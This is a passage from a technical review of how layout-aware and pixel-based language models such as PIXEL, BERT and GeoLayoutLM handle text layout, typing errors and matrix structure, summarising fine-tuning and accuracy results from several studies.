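Correcting the labels lowered every score by about eight points. The models scored far lower without the larger boxes they were trained with, but fine-tuning them on word boxes alone brought their scores back to between 79.7 and 83.3. Disturbing the boxes hardly lowered GeoLayoutLM's scores. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the coordinates during its pretraining.

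The models also found only 53–60% of items with complex layouts, such as those that run over several lines, compared with 84–87% of all items. This result is relevant to unusual layout, although the models were tested on finding items on forms, not on labelling whole texts.

Layout-aware models suit documents that already have coordinates. A comment typed into a website has none. A program could calculate them from line breaks and spaces, but it would have to assume a font and line width, which may differ from those on readers' screens.

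### Reading text as an image

The remaining option is to give the model a picture of the text. PIXEL, a model from 2023, divides the picture into small patches and learns in pretraining to fill in missing ones, much as BERT fills in missing words. It has no subword vocabulary, so a wrong letter changes part of the picture but not how a word is split into tokens.

Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, compared PIXEL with BERT as classifiers. Typing errors reduced PIXEL's accuracy much less than BERT's, and PIXEL could outperform BERT when there were many errors. On clean film-review phrases, however, PIXEL scored 85.9% and BERT 92.3%.

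PIXEL was also harder to fine-tune. The team trained both models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with ten runs at each of six learning rates, which set how much the weights change at each step. BERT trained successfully in every run, while PIXEL succeeded in at most nine of the ten runs at each learning rate, and in none at the lowest and highest. Raising the rate from 0.00004 to 0.00005 reduced its successful runs from nine to zero. When training worked, PIXEL typically needed 21 passes through the data to reach its best result, compared with three for BERT.

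Tang and colleagues attribute part of this difficulty to pretraining, in which PIXEL learns to reconstruct pictures and ends up with less easily usable information about meaning. When they froze the pretrained network and trained only a final layer to label reviews, PIXEL scored 66.7% and BERT 86.1%. Training PIXEL on another language task beforehand made fine-tuning more reliable.

A model that reads text as images can be as fast as one that reads the text directly. *See the Text* (2025) used image encoders from models already trained on both pictures and language. On three language tasks, this approach matched a text-based model with 4.43 times fewer tokens and 70.5% less computation.

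Using pixels doesn't guarantee that the model receives the layout, either. PIXEL draws its text as one long strip, one line high, so letters in a column still end up far apart. The model in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) draws each token separately and processes the pictures in sequence. This helps with altered letters, because the pictures still look similar, but it doesn't show which letter stood above which. To preserve columns, the program has to draw the whole page as readers would see it. In Lo and colleagues' matrix experiment, pictures of a matrix helped only when they kept its rows and columns.

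A model that reads the whole page as an image still needs suitable training. Lo and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of matrices from 12 × 12 to 16 × 16. The image model transposed at least 95.4% of matrices correctly at every size in that range, while the text model fell to 57.4% on the largest. Both had trouble with matrices larger than those in their training data.

Chong suggests that image models shown pictures made of characters respond to the sharp edges of the individual characters and miss the larger shape. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-5's accuracy on such pictures hardly changed when they used a font with letters of different widths, which misaligns the columns. They infer that the model mostly recognises the characters instead of working out their positions.
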